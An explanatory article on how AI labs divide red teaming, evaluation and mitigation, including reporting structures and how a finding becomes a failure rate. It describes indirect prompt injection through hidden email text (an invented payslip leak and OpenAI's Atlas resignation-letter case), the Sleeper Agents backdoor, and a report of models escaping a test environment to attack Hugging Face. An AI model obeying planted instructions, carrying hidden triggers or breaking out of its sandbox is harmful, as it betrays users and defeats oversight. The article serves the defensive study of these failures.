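# How AI labs divide work between red teams, evaluation teams and mitigation engineers

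## The three jobs and how a finding passes between them

Before an AI lab (a company that trains large AI models) releases a new model, its staff try to make the model fail, measure how often it fails, and fix what they can. These three jobs are easiest to tell apart by what each produces.

Red teaming produces an example. A red team is a group of people, often with automated tools, who try to make a system fail as an attacker or an unlucky user might. When they succeed, they have a prompt, a document or a whole conversation, along with the system's bad response, which proves the failure exists. Evaluation produces an estimate. An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test with a fixed procedure and scoring rule that measures how often or how well a model does something. The evaluation team builds these tests, runs them and interprets the results. Mitigation produces a changed system. A mitigation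 is anything that makes a failure rarer or less harmful, such as retraining, a filter, monitoring or a limit on access. Mitigation engineers, whom some labs call a safeguards team, build and maintain these changes.

None of these products can replace another. In 2025, after a workshop on AI testing, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot show that there are none, and does not quantify the risk. Yet people often take "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. A red team's failure to find flaws is also weak evidence of safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources, and their results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many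 rounds of attack they run.

The terms "red team" and "blue team" came to AI from the military by way of computer security. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the formal term to the 1960s, when a US "red team" modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" represented the United States. In computer security, the red team emulates an adversary's attack on an organisation and the blue team defends its systems, according to *Red Team Blue Team Approach* from NIST, the US standards agency. In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together in repeated rounds instead of exchanging reports. This can follow a secret attack instead of replacing it. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), which covers attack tests on European financial firms, the two sides normally start cooperating only after the secret phase ends. In an AI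 lab, the mitigation engineers are the closest equivalent to a blue team.

### Red teaming and benchmarking

A benchmark is an evaluation that many people run in the same form so that they can compare models. It is easy to confuse with red teaming, since both involve sending a model nasty prompts and checking its responses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, devotes the third of its eight lessons to the difference, arguing that benchmarks "measure preexisting notions of harm". Before a benchmark can exist, somebody has to name the harm, collect prompts for it and decide what counts as a bad answer, and nobody has done that work yet when a model gains a new ability.

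In one of their cases, the team wanted to know whether a language model could talk people into risky behaviour. They wrote a prompt assuring the model that no user would come to harm, added a description of persuasion tactics, and connected the model to software that converts between text and speech. The result was an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. A dataset of harmful prompts would be very unlikely to have revealed this risk, because much of the danger came from combining the parts.

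Lesson 6 concerns the opposite gap, which is what a red team still does not know once it has found an example. A model's output varies from run to run, so one harmful response does not show how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another. It also does not show why the prompt worked, which would help predict which other prompts would work. People may also disagree about whether the response was harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast this with ordinary security flaws, which are usually reproducible and explainable. That may be why security has managed for so long with a red team and a blue team, since nobody needs a separate group to estimate how often a break-in works if it works every time.

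In practice, red teaming and evaluation overlap. To test an image generator for gender bias, the same Microsoft team wrote prompts that didn't specify people's gender, ran each one 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. That is closer to evaluation because it involves counting. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes the relationship between the two as still unsettled. What the work is called matters less than what it produces, because after a team has shown that something can happen, someone still has to find out how often. Red teaming therefore usually comes first. Microsoft advises customers who build on its AI services to do a first round of manual red teaming and then measure systematically. The red team's findings can then be used to write items for the next benchmark.

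### One finding, from discovery to release

In an invented example, a lab plans to release an email assistant, a language model that can read a user's inbox, summarise it, and write and send messages. A red teamer sends a test account an ordinary-looking meeting request. The email includes a line below the signature, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the user's latest payslip to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant writes it but also forwards the payslip. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads while working, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

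The red teamer now has one email and one leaked payslip. The evaluation team needs a good deal more than that:

- the exact email, the version of the model, and the assistant's settings and permissions
- a full record of what the assistant did
- the number of attempts, including the ones that failed
- the threat model, meaning a statement of who might cause the harm, by what route, with what means and with what result

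The threat model here is a stranger who knows only the victim's address, which makes the finding far more serious than one that requires a stolen password. OpenAI asks its outside red teamers for much of this information. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the prompts and outputs, the category of the finding, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level. The 17 practitioners whom Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed for *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* agreed that a report should also include information that someone can use to build a fix, but reporting remains inconsistent.

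A lab has to define a failure before it can count them. Emails often contain legitimate instructions ("please forward this to Anna"), and a user may want the assistant to act on some of them. Ahmad and colleagues call separating failures from acceptable behaviour a key challenge after a red-teaming campaign. Staff check whether an existing policy covers each example, and if none does, they must decide whether to write one or change the behaviour they want from the model.

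Once a rule is settled, the evaluation team turns the single email into a test set. They vary the wording of the hidden line, its position, the attacker's goal and the user's request, and they add harmless emails to check that the assistant still does its ordinary work. Then they run the assistant on the whole set and count the failures. For example, in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks on AI agents, between 1 and 10 of the 50 email attacks succeeded (2% to 20%), depending on the model. Someone who tried only five of those emails on the most resistant model would most likely have seen none succeed.

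The mitigation engineers receive the failing cases, sorted by kind of attack, along with the failure rate before any repair. Without that baseline nobody can tell whether the repair did anything. They do not receive everything, though. The evaluation team keeps some attacks back, and these withheld attacks later show whether the fix generalizes or merely blocks the emails that the engineers had seen. The engineers might retrain the model to ignore instructions inside mail, filter incoming messages, or make the assistant ask the user before it sends anything. They hand back the changed system with a note of what they changed, which attacks they worked from, and what the change costs the user. (A confirmation box on every message is safe and extremely annoying.)

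The evaluation team then reruns the test, including the withheld attacks, and the red team attacks the repaired assistant again, perhaps for several rounds. Microsoft recommends the same sequence to its customers, calling the steps map, measure, mitigate and operate, and tells them to measure again once the mitigations are in place.

The release decision comes last. It is the formal choice to ship, delay, restrict or stop. The people who make it need to know what the original failure was, how often it occurred before and after the fix, which attacks still work, and what nobody tested. With that information, they might ship the assistant, or ship it without the power to write to new addresses. They would have to guess if all they had was a line reading "prompt injection issue found and mitigated".

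OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a real case that comes close. OpenAI trained a language model by trial and error to act as an automated attacker and hijack the agent in its Atlas browser. In a demonstration, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the new version to all Atlas users. The account describes the discovery in detail and the repair fairly clearly, but it gives no success rate for the attacks before or after the repair, so readers cannot tell how much the repair achieved.

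### Why labs split the work, and what the split costs

The three jobs don't strictly require three teams. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming for generative AI, found that the same people often moved between finding risks and building fixes, partly because the systems needed constant adaptation and partly because resources were short.

One reason to split the jobs anyway is that they call for different skills. A good attacker needs imagination and sometimes specialist knowledge; Bullwinkel and colleagues relied on experts to judge output in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. Building a fair test set draws more on statistics, and repairing a model takes people who can train one. Another reason is the volume of work. By October 2024 the Microsoft team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. That was too many to test by hand, let alone fix,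 so the product teams build the repairs.

The reason most relevant to safety is that people judge their own work poorly. An engineer who has spent a month on a filter knows which attacks it stops, tends to try those, and wants to be finished. Ahmad and colleagues make the related argument that bringing in outside experts reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest". They are explaining their own lab's practice and don't measure how large the bias is, but AI engineers are probably not exempt from it.

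The drawback of dividing the work is that each handoff loses information. Hospitals have measured such losses. In *Impact of Education on Trauma Patients' Handover Quality*, which covered 438 patients, staff failed to hand over 18% of patients at the change of shift, and 6% after training and a checklist. The average handover grew from 1.22 to 1.58 minutes. In *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department*, a structured format raised the amount of key information that physicians remembered by 16%. These figures do not apply directly to AI labs, because a written bug report should lose less information than a conversation at the end of a night shift. But people at labs probably also drop things without noticing, and a fixed format probably helps there too.

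In the email case, the loss could be a single detail. Suppose the attack works only when the user asks for a summary of several messages at once, but the red team's report is shortened along the way to "assistant follows hidden instructions in email". The evaluation team tests one message at a time, measures a success rate near zero and closes the matter, even though everyone has done their job. In its guidance for banks, the ECB warns of a related problem, that differences in knowledge and expertise make it harder for attackers and defenders to understand each other. It recommends regular checkpoints to confirm that each side follows what the other is doing.

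Findings also get lost between companies. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models. OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues want AI labs to treat reporting as a joint duty, as established security teams do. The red team demonstrates the flaw and argues fairly for how serious it is, and the organisation that owns the system works with the red team on the fix. Feffer and colleagues propose a more basic measure, a list of questions for the end of every red-teaming exercise, including who is in charge of implementing the mitigation and how anyone will evaluate whether it worked.

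### The release timeline

The three jobs overlap in time, and what a test can reveal depends on when it happens. Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs. The earliest tests use training checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in development. A finding at this stage can shape the rest of the model's training. But a checkpoint without its later training is awkward to use and may be less capable than the finished model, and safeguards added afterwards can make the finding obsolete.

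The release candidate is the version that the lab intends to ship, with refusals, filters and other safeguards in place. Tests of this version come much closer to what users will encounter, though they may still omit defences that operate only in live service, such as abuse detection and response. Timing is also a problem, because a serious finding in the last week before release leaves engineers little time to retrain the model and makes a quick filter more attractive.

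The email failure would probably surface late, because an early checkpoint isn't connected to a mail account, and until it is, a hidden line in a meeting request can't do any damage. CSET points out that red-teaming a language model alone will not expose weaknesses that arise from its connections to other services. Even a lab with a good red team will miss the failure if it finishes red teaming before the product team builds the assistant.

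The lab can test the complete system, including its live defences, only at launch, when users also have access to it. Monitoring then takes over as a source of findings, and the work starts again because both the product and the attackers keep changing. OpenAI uses techniques it observes from outside attackers in its automated red teaming, so an attack on one user can become a test case for the next version.

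## Deciding which team does what and whom it reports to

A lab that splits finding, measuring and repairing problems among several teams also has to decide whom each team reports to. The executive at the top of a team's reporting line sets its budget, approves its promotions and is usually the first executive to hear about a finding that could delay a launch. Labs have made different choices, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Google changed theirs.

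### How five companies arrange the work

Microsoft separates red teaming from mitigation most sharply. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, its AI Red Team's task is only to identify risks, while product teams get the resources to develop mitigations. The red team also contributes to measurement. It works out categories of harmful content with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and helps build probes to measure new kinds of harm. Microsoft established the team in 2018, building on existing red-teaming efforts, and at first it mostly looked for conventional security flaws and ways to fool the simpler machine-learning models of the time.

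A central team suits a company with many products. After attacking a hundred of them, the team has seen many of the tricks before, and it has no work of its own to defend because it didn't build the products. But it has no engineers to assign to repairs. If it found the hidden-payslip flaw in an email assistant, the product team would have to weigh the repair against everything else on its list.

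Anthropic divides the work by the kind of question. Its Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what a model can do. In March 2026 Anthropic put this team into the new Anthropic Institute, along with the groups that study how people use AI and how it affects jobs. Jack Clark, a co-founder, leads the Institute as head of public benefit. The Public Policy department, which argues for the company's positions on matters such as export controls, has a different head. The people who look for dangerous abilities therefore work neither for the executives who train the models nor for the policy department. The Institute's stated goal is to tell the world what Anthropic is learning, which should make it easier for the team to publish its findings.

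A second group, Alignment Science, studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which Evan Hubinger introduced in January 2024. It attacks the company's alignment methods and evaluations and tries to show by experiment how they could fail. In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), for example, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The model would have passed an evaluation that mentioned only 2023, and a lab is unlikely to find such a flaw unless somebody has the job of attacking its evaluations.

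Safeguards, the fourth group, deals with live service. It builds deployment infrastructure and safety mechanisms, and maintains the rules for users. In 2025 Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team that does both red teaming and mitigation, which Microsoft keeps separate. The team works on automated red teaming, making models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and monitoring for misuse. Because it works closely with the rest of Safeguards, it can find out quickly whether its defences work, and it gets practice at putting them into a real product.

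OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams so often that any description of them needs a date. In 2023, it replaced its trust and safety division with three teams after the division's head stepped down, according to *Openai split its trust and safety team* (2023), a summary of reporting by The Information. Safety Systems would work on deploying current models safely, Superalignment on aligning future AI that surpasses humans, and Preparedness on safety assessments. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and another group, AGI Readiness, in 2024. A further group, Mission Alignment, ended in February 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*.

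A list of what remained comes from Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member who testified in 2026 in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Verge's trial coverage, in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, gives Kolter's list:

- Safety Systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- Preparedness, which deals with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework (a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each requires)
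- Alignment, which helps train models to act in line with human values
- Model Policy, which develops the Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations

Kolter added that other teams had taken over some of the dissolved groups' research. Safety Systems both built guardrails and ran evaluations, so some of the people measuring failures already shared a boss with some of the people fixing them.

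In July 2026 Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. In a memo to staff, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) also quotes Chen as wanting safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

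Glaese reports to Chen, which drew criticism. The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, argued that the structure mattered more than the number of safety leaders who had left. The July change was less of a break than it looked, because safety already reported to Chen some months earlier, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which cites The Information. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called it the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

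In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story and later added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

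In both accounts, different people handle different kinds of catastrophic risk, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call them a team. The detail about Jain matters more, because The Next Web had complained that no single team had an overall view of the risks any longer. If all the subject leaders report to the head of safety, at least one person can have that view, though that person is two levels below the chief research officer.

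OpenAI does have safety oversight that doesn't go through Chen. Kolter chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, which, according to the OpenAI Foundation, governs safety and security practices across the company. As directors, the committee's members can question the executives who run the tests, but they don't run tests themselves.

Google has moved some responsibility teams closer to model development and others into a central group. Early in 2024, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, Google was restructuring a small team that checked projects against its AI principles. The team sat in the compliance office of the global affairs division and had lost its leader. That April, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that Responsible AI teams from Google Research would join Google DeepMind, the lab behind the Gemini models, "to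 be closer to where the models are built". Google had moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group, where it was investing more in testing.

The direction reversed in August 2026. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September for global affairs, the division that also runs lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) credits the story to Erin Woo at the Wall Street Journal, who had seen the internal email.

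Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that staff feared for the independence of their research. They also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company answered that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would help them inform the safety of models and products. Google wanted the testers close to other responsibility staff, while the testers wanted to stay close to the model's developers, for much the same reason that Pichai had given in 2024.

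In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into the group that built its generative AI products.

### Four kinds of boss

Testers can report to the executives in charge of training models, running products, or dealing with governments and the public, or to a separate risk function that neither builds nor sells anything. The table compares the likely practical effects of each arrangement. Its entries are judgements based on the cases above and on how companies generally behave, and any of them could be wrong for a particular lab.

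| Testers report to | Access to models | Distance from launch pressure | Power to get repairs made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Early and deep, including versions still in training | Short, because the same executive owes the company a finished model | Strong for retraining, weaker for product settings |
| Product | Good for the complete product, late for the model inside it | Shortest | Strong for filters and permissions, weak for retraining |
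| Policy or global affairs | On request | Long, though policy staff have other interests to protect | Weak, because the engineers work for someone else |
| Separate risk function | Depends on a written right to see everything | Longest, if its head answers to the chief executive or board | Weak from day to day, strong if it can hold up a release |

The payslip leak shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose the red teamer who finds it works for the head of research. That would make it easier to get the model retrained to ignore instructions hidden in mail, but the head of research has also promised a finished model by the end of the month. In a product team, the red teamer could try the attack on a working mailbox from the first day and might get a confirmation box added within the week, but would find it harder to ask another department to retrain its model because of one email.

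A red teamer in global affairs has no launch date to meet, but nobody there builds the assistant, so the red teamer may hear about the mail feature too late to test it properly. A demonstration that the company's assistant leaks payslips is also awkward for policy colleagues who are telling legislators that the industry can regulate itself. The reporting on Google gives no sign that anyone has suppressed a finding for this reason, but the staff could reasonably worry about it.

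The risk function is free to take unpopular positions, but its influence depends on two powers that don't appear on an organisation chart, the right to examine any model at any stage and the authority to stop a release. With neither power, it mostly gives written advice. The authority to stop a release also helps get problems fixed, because engineers tend to find time for a problem once it is the only thing delaying a launch.

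### The case for putting testers beside engineers

Much of what a tester needs to know is never written down. Engineers mention over lunch that the assistant will be able to send mail from next week, or that they have switched off a filter because it kept blocking invoices. A tester who is in the room can test the change that afternoon, while one in another division works from a specification that may be out of date. The Google staff who feared not knowing which questions to ask were worried about this problem. It may be their most serious objection, because freedom to publish doesn't help a tester report flaws in a feature they were never told about.

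Chen's reason was speed. A lab that releases two models a year can tolerate a six-week queue for a central team, but when releases come every few weeks, either the lab ships before the results arrive or the testers cut their work down to fit. Testers on the development team can start on an early version, learn what the next one will change, and get their answers sooner. Anthropic gave rapid feedback on its safety solutions as a reason for tying its Safeguards Research Team to the people who run the defences.

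Having testers work closely with mitigation engineers also helps with repairs. A tester who sits with the engineers can show them the attack, so less information is lost in the handoff. A tester who knows how the system works is more likely to suggest a workable fix. Engineers are also more willing to accept bad news from a colleague who has helped them before than from a department they meet only when something is wrong. If safety belongs to a separate department, engineers may stop thinking of it as their own job.

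The Next Web is critical of OpenAI's changes but fairly points out that central teams can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and that the staff who write the assessments may not be those who know the models best. Subject knowledge matters too, because someone who builds tests of hacking ability will learn more from working with hacking specialists every day than from sharing an office with biologists.

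OpenAI's record since the change offers a little support. According to The Next Web, the company slowed its next model in early August 2026 after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what OpenAI called a critical threshold. So a lab whose safety staff answered to research could still hold back a model. But OpenAI did not disclose who made that decision, and one case a few weeks after a reorganisation is weak evidence of how the new structure will work in its second year, when the people who remember the old one have left.

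### The case for keeping testers apart

Testers who share a launch date with the engineers are likely to make small choices in the convenient direction somewhat more often than testers who don't. They make dozens of these choices without orders from above, such as how many attacks to try, how patient an attacker to imagine, and whether a borderline answer counts as a failure. A tester who tries only five emails on a fairly resistant assistant will usually report no failures, without being dishonest. This kind of bias is probably milder, more common and harder to see than a boss with a deadline burying bad results, which is the usual argument for separating the teams.

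Testers who work alongside a system's designers learn where to look for flaws, but they also pick up the designers' assumptions about which parts are safe. If everyone on the team believes that no attacker would hide text in a meeting request, nobody will test for it.

Separate teams for biology and cybersecurity may also come to apply different standards, and the executive who compares their reports may not notice. Some failures involve more than one team's subject. In the incident that preceded OpenAI's summer changes, its models broke out of a test environment, coordinated with each other and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. That concerned cybersecurity specialists, alignment specialists and whoever ran the test environment. A single team responsible for catastrophic risk has less excuse for assuming that somebody else is dealing with such a failure. The Next Web also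 argues that a named team helps accountability, because regulators, reporters and a lab's own staff can point to it afterwards and ask what it did.

A team that both attacks and defends also has trouble withholding attacks from its defenders, because the same person may write the attacks and train the filter. A research team can still produce excellent defences this way, but someone outside the team should hold the final test.

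I would choose between an outside team and an embedded one by which loss the lab can more easily make up for, and access is easier to restore than independence. A lab can give an outside team accounts, early versions and a seat in the planning meeting, and it can check whether the team has them. It is harder to check whether an embedded tester tried only five emails because five seemed enough.

### Why red teams fail

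The US military had this argument before AI labs did. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* in 2003. The board used "red team" more broadly than AI labs do. Besides people who play the enemy, it included devil's advocates and groups that offer judgement from outside an organisation's normal processes. It gave several reasons why such teams fail:

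- The team doesn't take its assignment seriously.
- It loses its independence and the bureaucracy captures it.
- It is too far from the people who make decisions, and they ignore it.
- It has too little contact with the blue team, who come to see it as one more critic on the sidelines.
- It leaks its findings to outsiders and loses the decision makers' trust.

A company that moves its red team further from the rest of the organisation to prevent capture can easily end up ignoring it, and moving an ignored team closer can easily lead to capture. Google's testers seem to fear both problems at once, since they expect to be further from the engineers and closer to the lobbyists.

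The board wanted red teams to have "top cover", meaning a senior leader who protects them when their findings are unwelcome, along with frequent contact with the blue team and carefully chosen staff. This remedy did not require finding the perfect distance between the two teams, so Microsoft's, Anthropic's or OpenAI's arrangement could satisfy it, depending on the executive. Its weakness is that the red team loses that protection when the executive leaves.

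People will soon stop showing their work to a red team that publishes everything. But a red team has a strong reason to leak its findings if its manager ignores them and it can't take them to someone more senior, so a company that wants the findings kept private needs to give the team a way to do that. The board based its list of causes on its members' experience and on programmes they examined. They did not count failures, so we can't tell from the list which cause is the most common.

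This suggests that the three teams may need to work at different distances from the engineers. Red teamers looking for new failures and the people who build repairs both gain a lot from sitting with the engineers. The evaluation team whose scores inform the release decision has more reason to report elsewhere, because its work is the easiest to skew slightly without anyone noticing. A tester can also sit with one group and report to another. For example, a red teamer might spend every day with the assistant's engineers while an executive outside research and product sets the red teamer's pay, approves the test plan and receives the results.

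### Three lines of defence

Banks and other regulated companies have a standard way of making this separation, called the three lines of defence. The Institute of Internal Auditors set it out in a 2013 position paper and revised it in 2020. In a bank, the first line is the people who take the risks, such as the staff who approve loans, and they are responsible for managing those risks. The second line is the risk and compliance departments, which set standards, help the first line meet them and challenge its judgement. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

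In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies. The first line would be researchers and product developers, and mitigation engineers normally belong there too. The second would be a risk team or similar, and the third would be internal audit. Schuett argued that the model could expose gaps in a company's risk coverage and help its board oversee management, but acknowledged that there was little evidence on how well it works.

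This scheme is a useful test because it places red teams and evaluation teams according to whom they answer to, whatever their job titles. Microsoft's AI Red Team looks like a second line to the product teams it tests. At OpenAI, safety teams that report through research are part of the first line, however stubborn and skilled they are. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does second-line work because it challenges other people's methods, but it would need to report outside alignment research to count fully as a second line.

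The model has a mixed reputation in finance. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, in a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, listed its weaknesses: companies reward the first line for taking risks, the second line often lacks independence and the expertise to challenge the first, and auditors' own assessments of risk can be inadequate or subjective. The lack of expertise is probably the worst of these for an AI lab. Few people can tell whether a test of biological weapons knowledge was hard enough, and most of those who can would rather build models or tests than audit them. A risk officer who can't judge the test has to take the evaluation team's word for it, so the second line approves the result without independently checking it.

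The European Union has built a version of this model into its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models, those that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". It divides responsibility for that risk into four roles:

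| Role | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risk, including tests, mitigations and serious incidents | Executives in charge of the activities that create it, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking it | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product |
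| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the rest is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

A company that assigns the roles this way is presumed to have met this part of the Code. One with a different arrangement may try to show that it is as good. Signatories also commit to giving the people in these roles enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

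OpenAI and Google both signed the Code in 2025. At OpenAI, Kolter's committee fits the oversight role, and Chen and Glaese are natural owners of the risk. Because both run research, neither could also do the monitoring under the Code's standard allocation, so OpenAI would have to give that role to another executive. Google's global affairs division doesn't train models or sell products, so its head could in principle take the monitoring role. On that point, the move that alarmed Google's testers fits the Code better than OpenAI's merger does. The move would still fall short if the testers are right about losing access to the Gemini developers' work.

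## Turning a red-team finding into a measurement

Whichever team a lab's testers belong to, someone has to turn their examples into numbers. In the email case, getting from one leaked payslip to a failure rate takes seven steps, and each step loses some of what the red teamer knew. The owners listed in the table are judgement calls, based mostly on the idea that people shouldn't assess their own work.

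| Step | Who should own it | What tends to get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the finding | The red teamer, with an evaluator present | Context, such as a long conversation or an unusual setting |
| State the general failure | The evaluation team, with the red teamer's agreement | The tester's hunch about why the attack worked |
| Write varied test cases | The evaluation team | Attacks that nobody on the team thought of |
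| Choose a scorer | The evaluation team and whoever writes the lab's policy | Severity, if every failure counts as one |
| Check the scorer against people | Reviewers who didn't build the scorer | Borderline cases and disagreements |
| Run repeated trials | The evaluation team | Differences between cases, which an average hides |
| Set a threshold | Whoever makes the release decision, before the results arrive | Uncertainty, once the answer is pass or fail |

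### From one email to 300

The red teamer first resends the email to the same version of the model with the same settings. Suppose the assistant leaks the payslip in 13 of 20 runs. Even if it leaked nothing in these runs, the team should keep the record of the original leak, because the attack might work once in a hundred tries or depend on something else in the inbox that day.

Next, the team describes the failure in general terms, such as "The assistant follows instructions in an incoming message and takes an action the user didn't ask for." "The assistant forwards payslips when it reads instructions in white text" is too narrow, since an engineer could fix that by deleting white text. "The assistant misuses email" is too vague to score. If the red teamer suspects that the attack works only when the assistant reads several messages at once, the description should include that condition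 so that the test cases vary the number of messages.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formalise this step by treating an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a team must specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers have and in what proportions, and what the attackers know and can do. A precise definition isn't enough, because a team could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

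The evaluation team then writes 300 variations on the original email, including translations. The mix of variations largely determines the result, because a set full of crude attacks will produce a low failure rate on almost any modern model. The mix also limits which results the team can compare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. A lab makes much the same mistake when it compares last year's success rate on one set of attacks with this year's on another. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change over time.

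### Scoring the runs

The simplest scorer for the email test is a few lines of code that check whether the assistant sent anything to an outside address. It is easy to run and its results are hard to dispute, but it would miss a payslip pasted into a calendar invitation, or a summary in which the assistant follows the hidden line and tells the user to "confirm your bank details with payroll". A second language model acting as judge would catch more of these cases but would also make some mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that such judges work well on simple questions, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science.

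A yes-or-no scorer also ignores severity, so moving a meeting by an hour and leaking a payslip each count as one failure. A graded scale records some of that difference. OpenAI's monitor for misconduct by its coding agents rates each case from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

To check the scorer, reviewers label a sample of runs without seeing its verdicts. Small scoring errors matter more than they appear to, particularly after a repair. Suppose a scorer catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 3% of harmless runs. If the true failure rate is 8%, the measured rate will be about 10%. If engineers then cut the true rate to 1%, the measured rate will be about 4%, because most of the flags are now false alarms. The measured rate therefore falls by only a little more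 than half when the true rate falls eightfold.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), human reviewers checked an automated grader of factual errors and agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements by hand, concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did, and kept it. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on the lab's own inspection. A team using such a grader should publish the agreement rate, as OpenAI did, and avoid drawing conclusions from small differences.

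### What 24 failures in 300 can show

In the email test, reviewers confirm 24 failures in 300 attempts, or 8%. Another 300 emails written the same way would give a somewhat different count, so the team reports a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 12%. If the team repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. An earlier version of the assistant that failed 6% of attempts on a test of this size might therefore be no better.

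That interval assumes 300 separate pieces of evidence. If the team had written only 100 emails and run each one three times, and the same eight had worked every time, the total would still be 24 in 300. But the team would have tested only 100 emails, so the interval should be about 4% to 15%. Rerunning an email only measures how reliably that attack works, so the team would need new emails to learn more about how widespread the weakness is.

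An average also doesn't show how the failures are spread across emails. One assistant might fall for 8% of emails every time and never for the rest, while another might fall for any email 8% of the time. Both score 8%, but an attacker who sends the second assistant the same email 15 times has about a 71% chance of getting through. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The average success rate on a single try barely changed except at the highest settings, but the spread of success rates across prompts changed a great deal.

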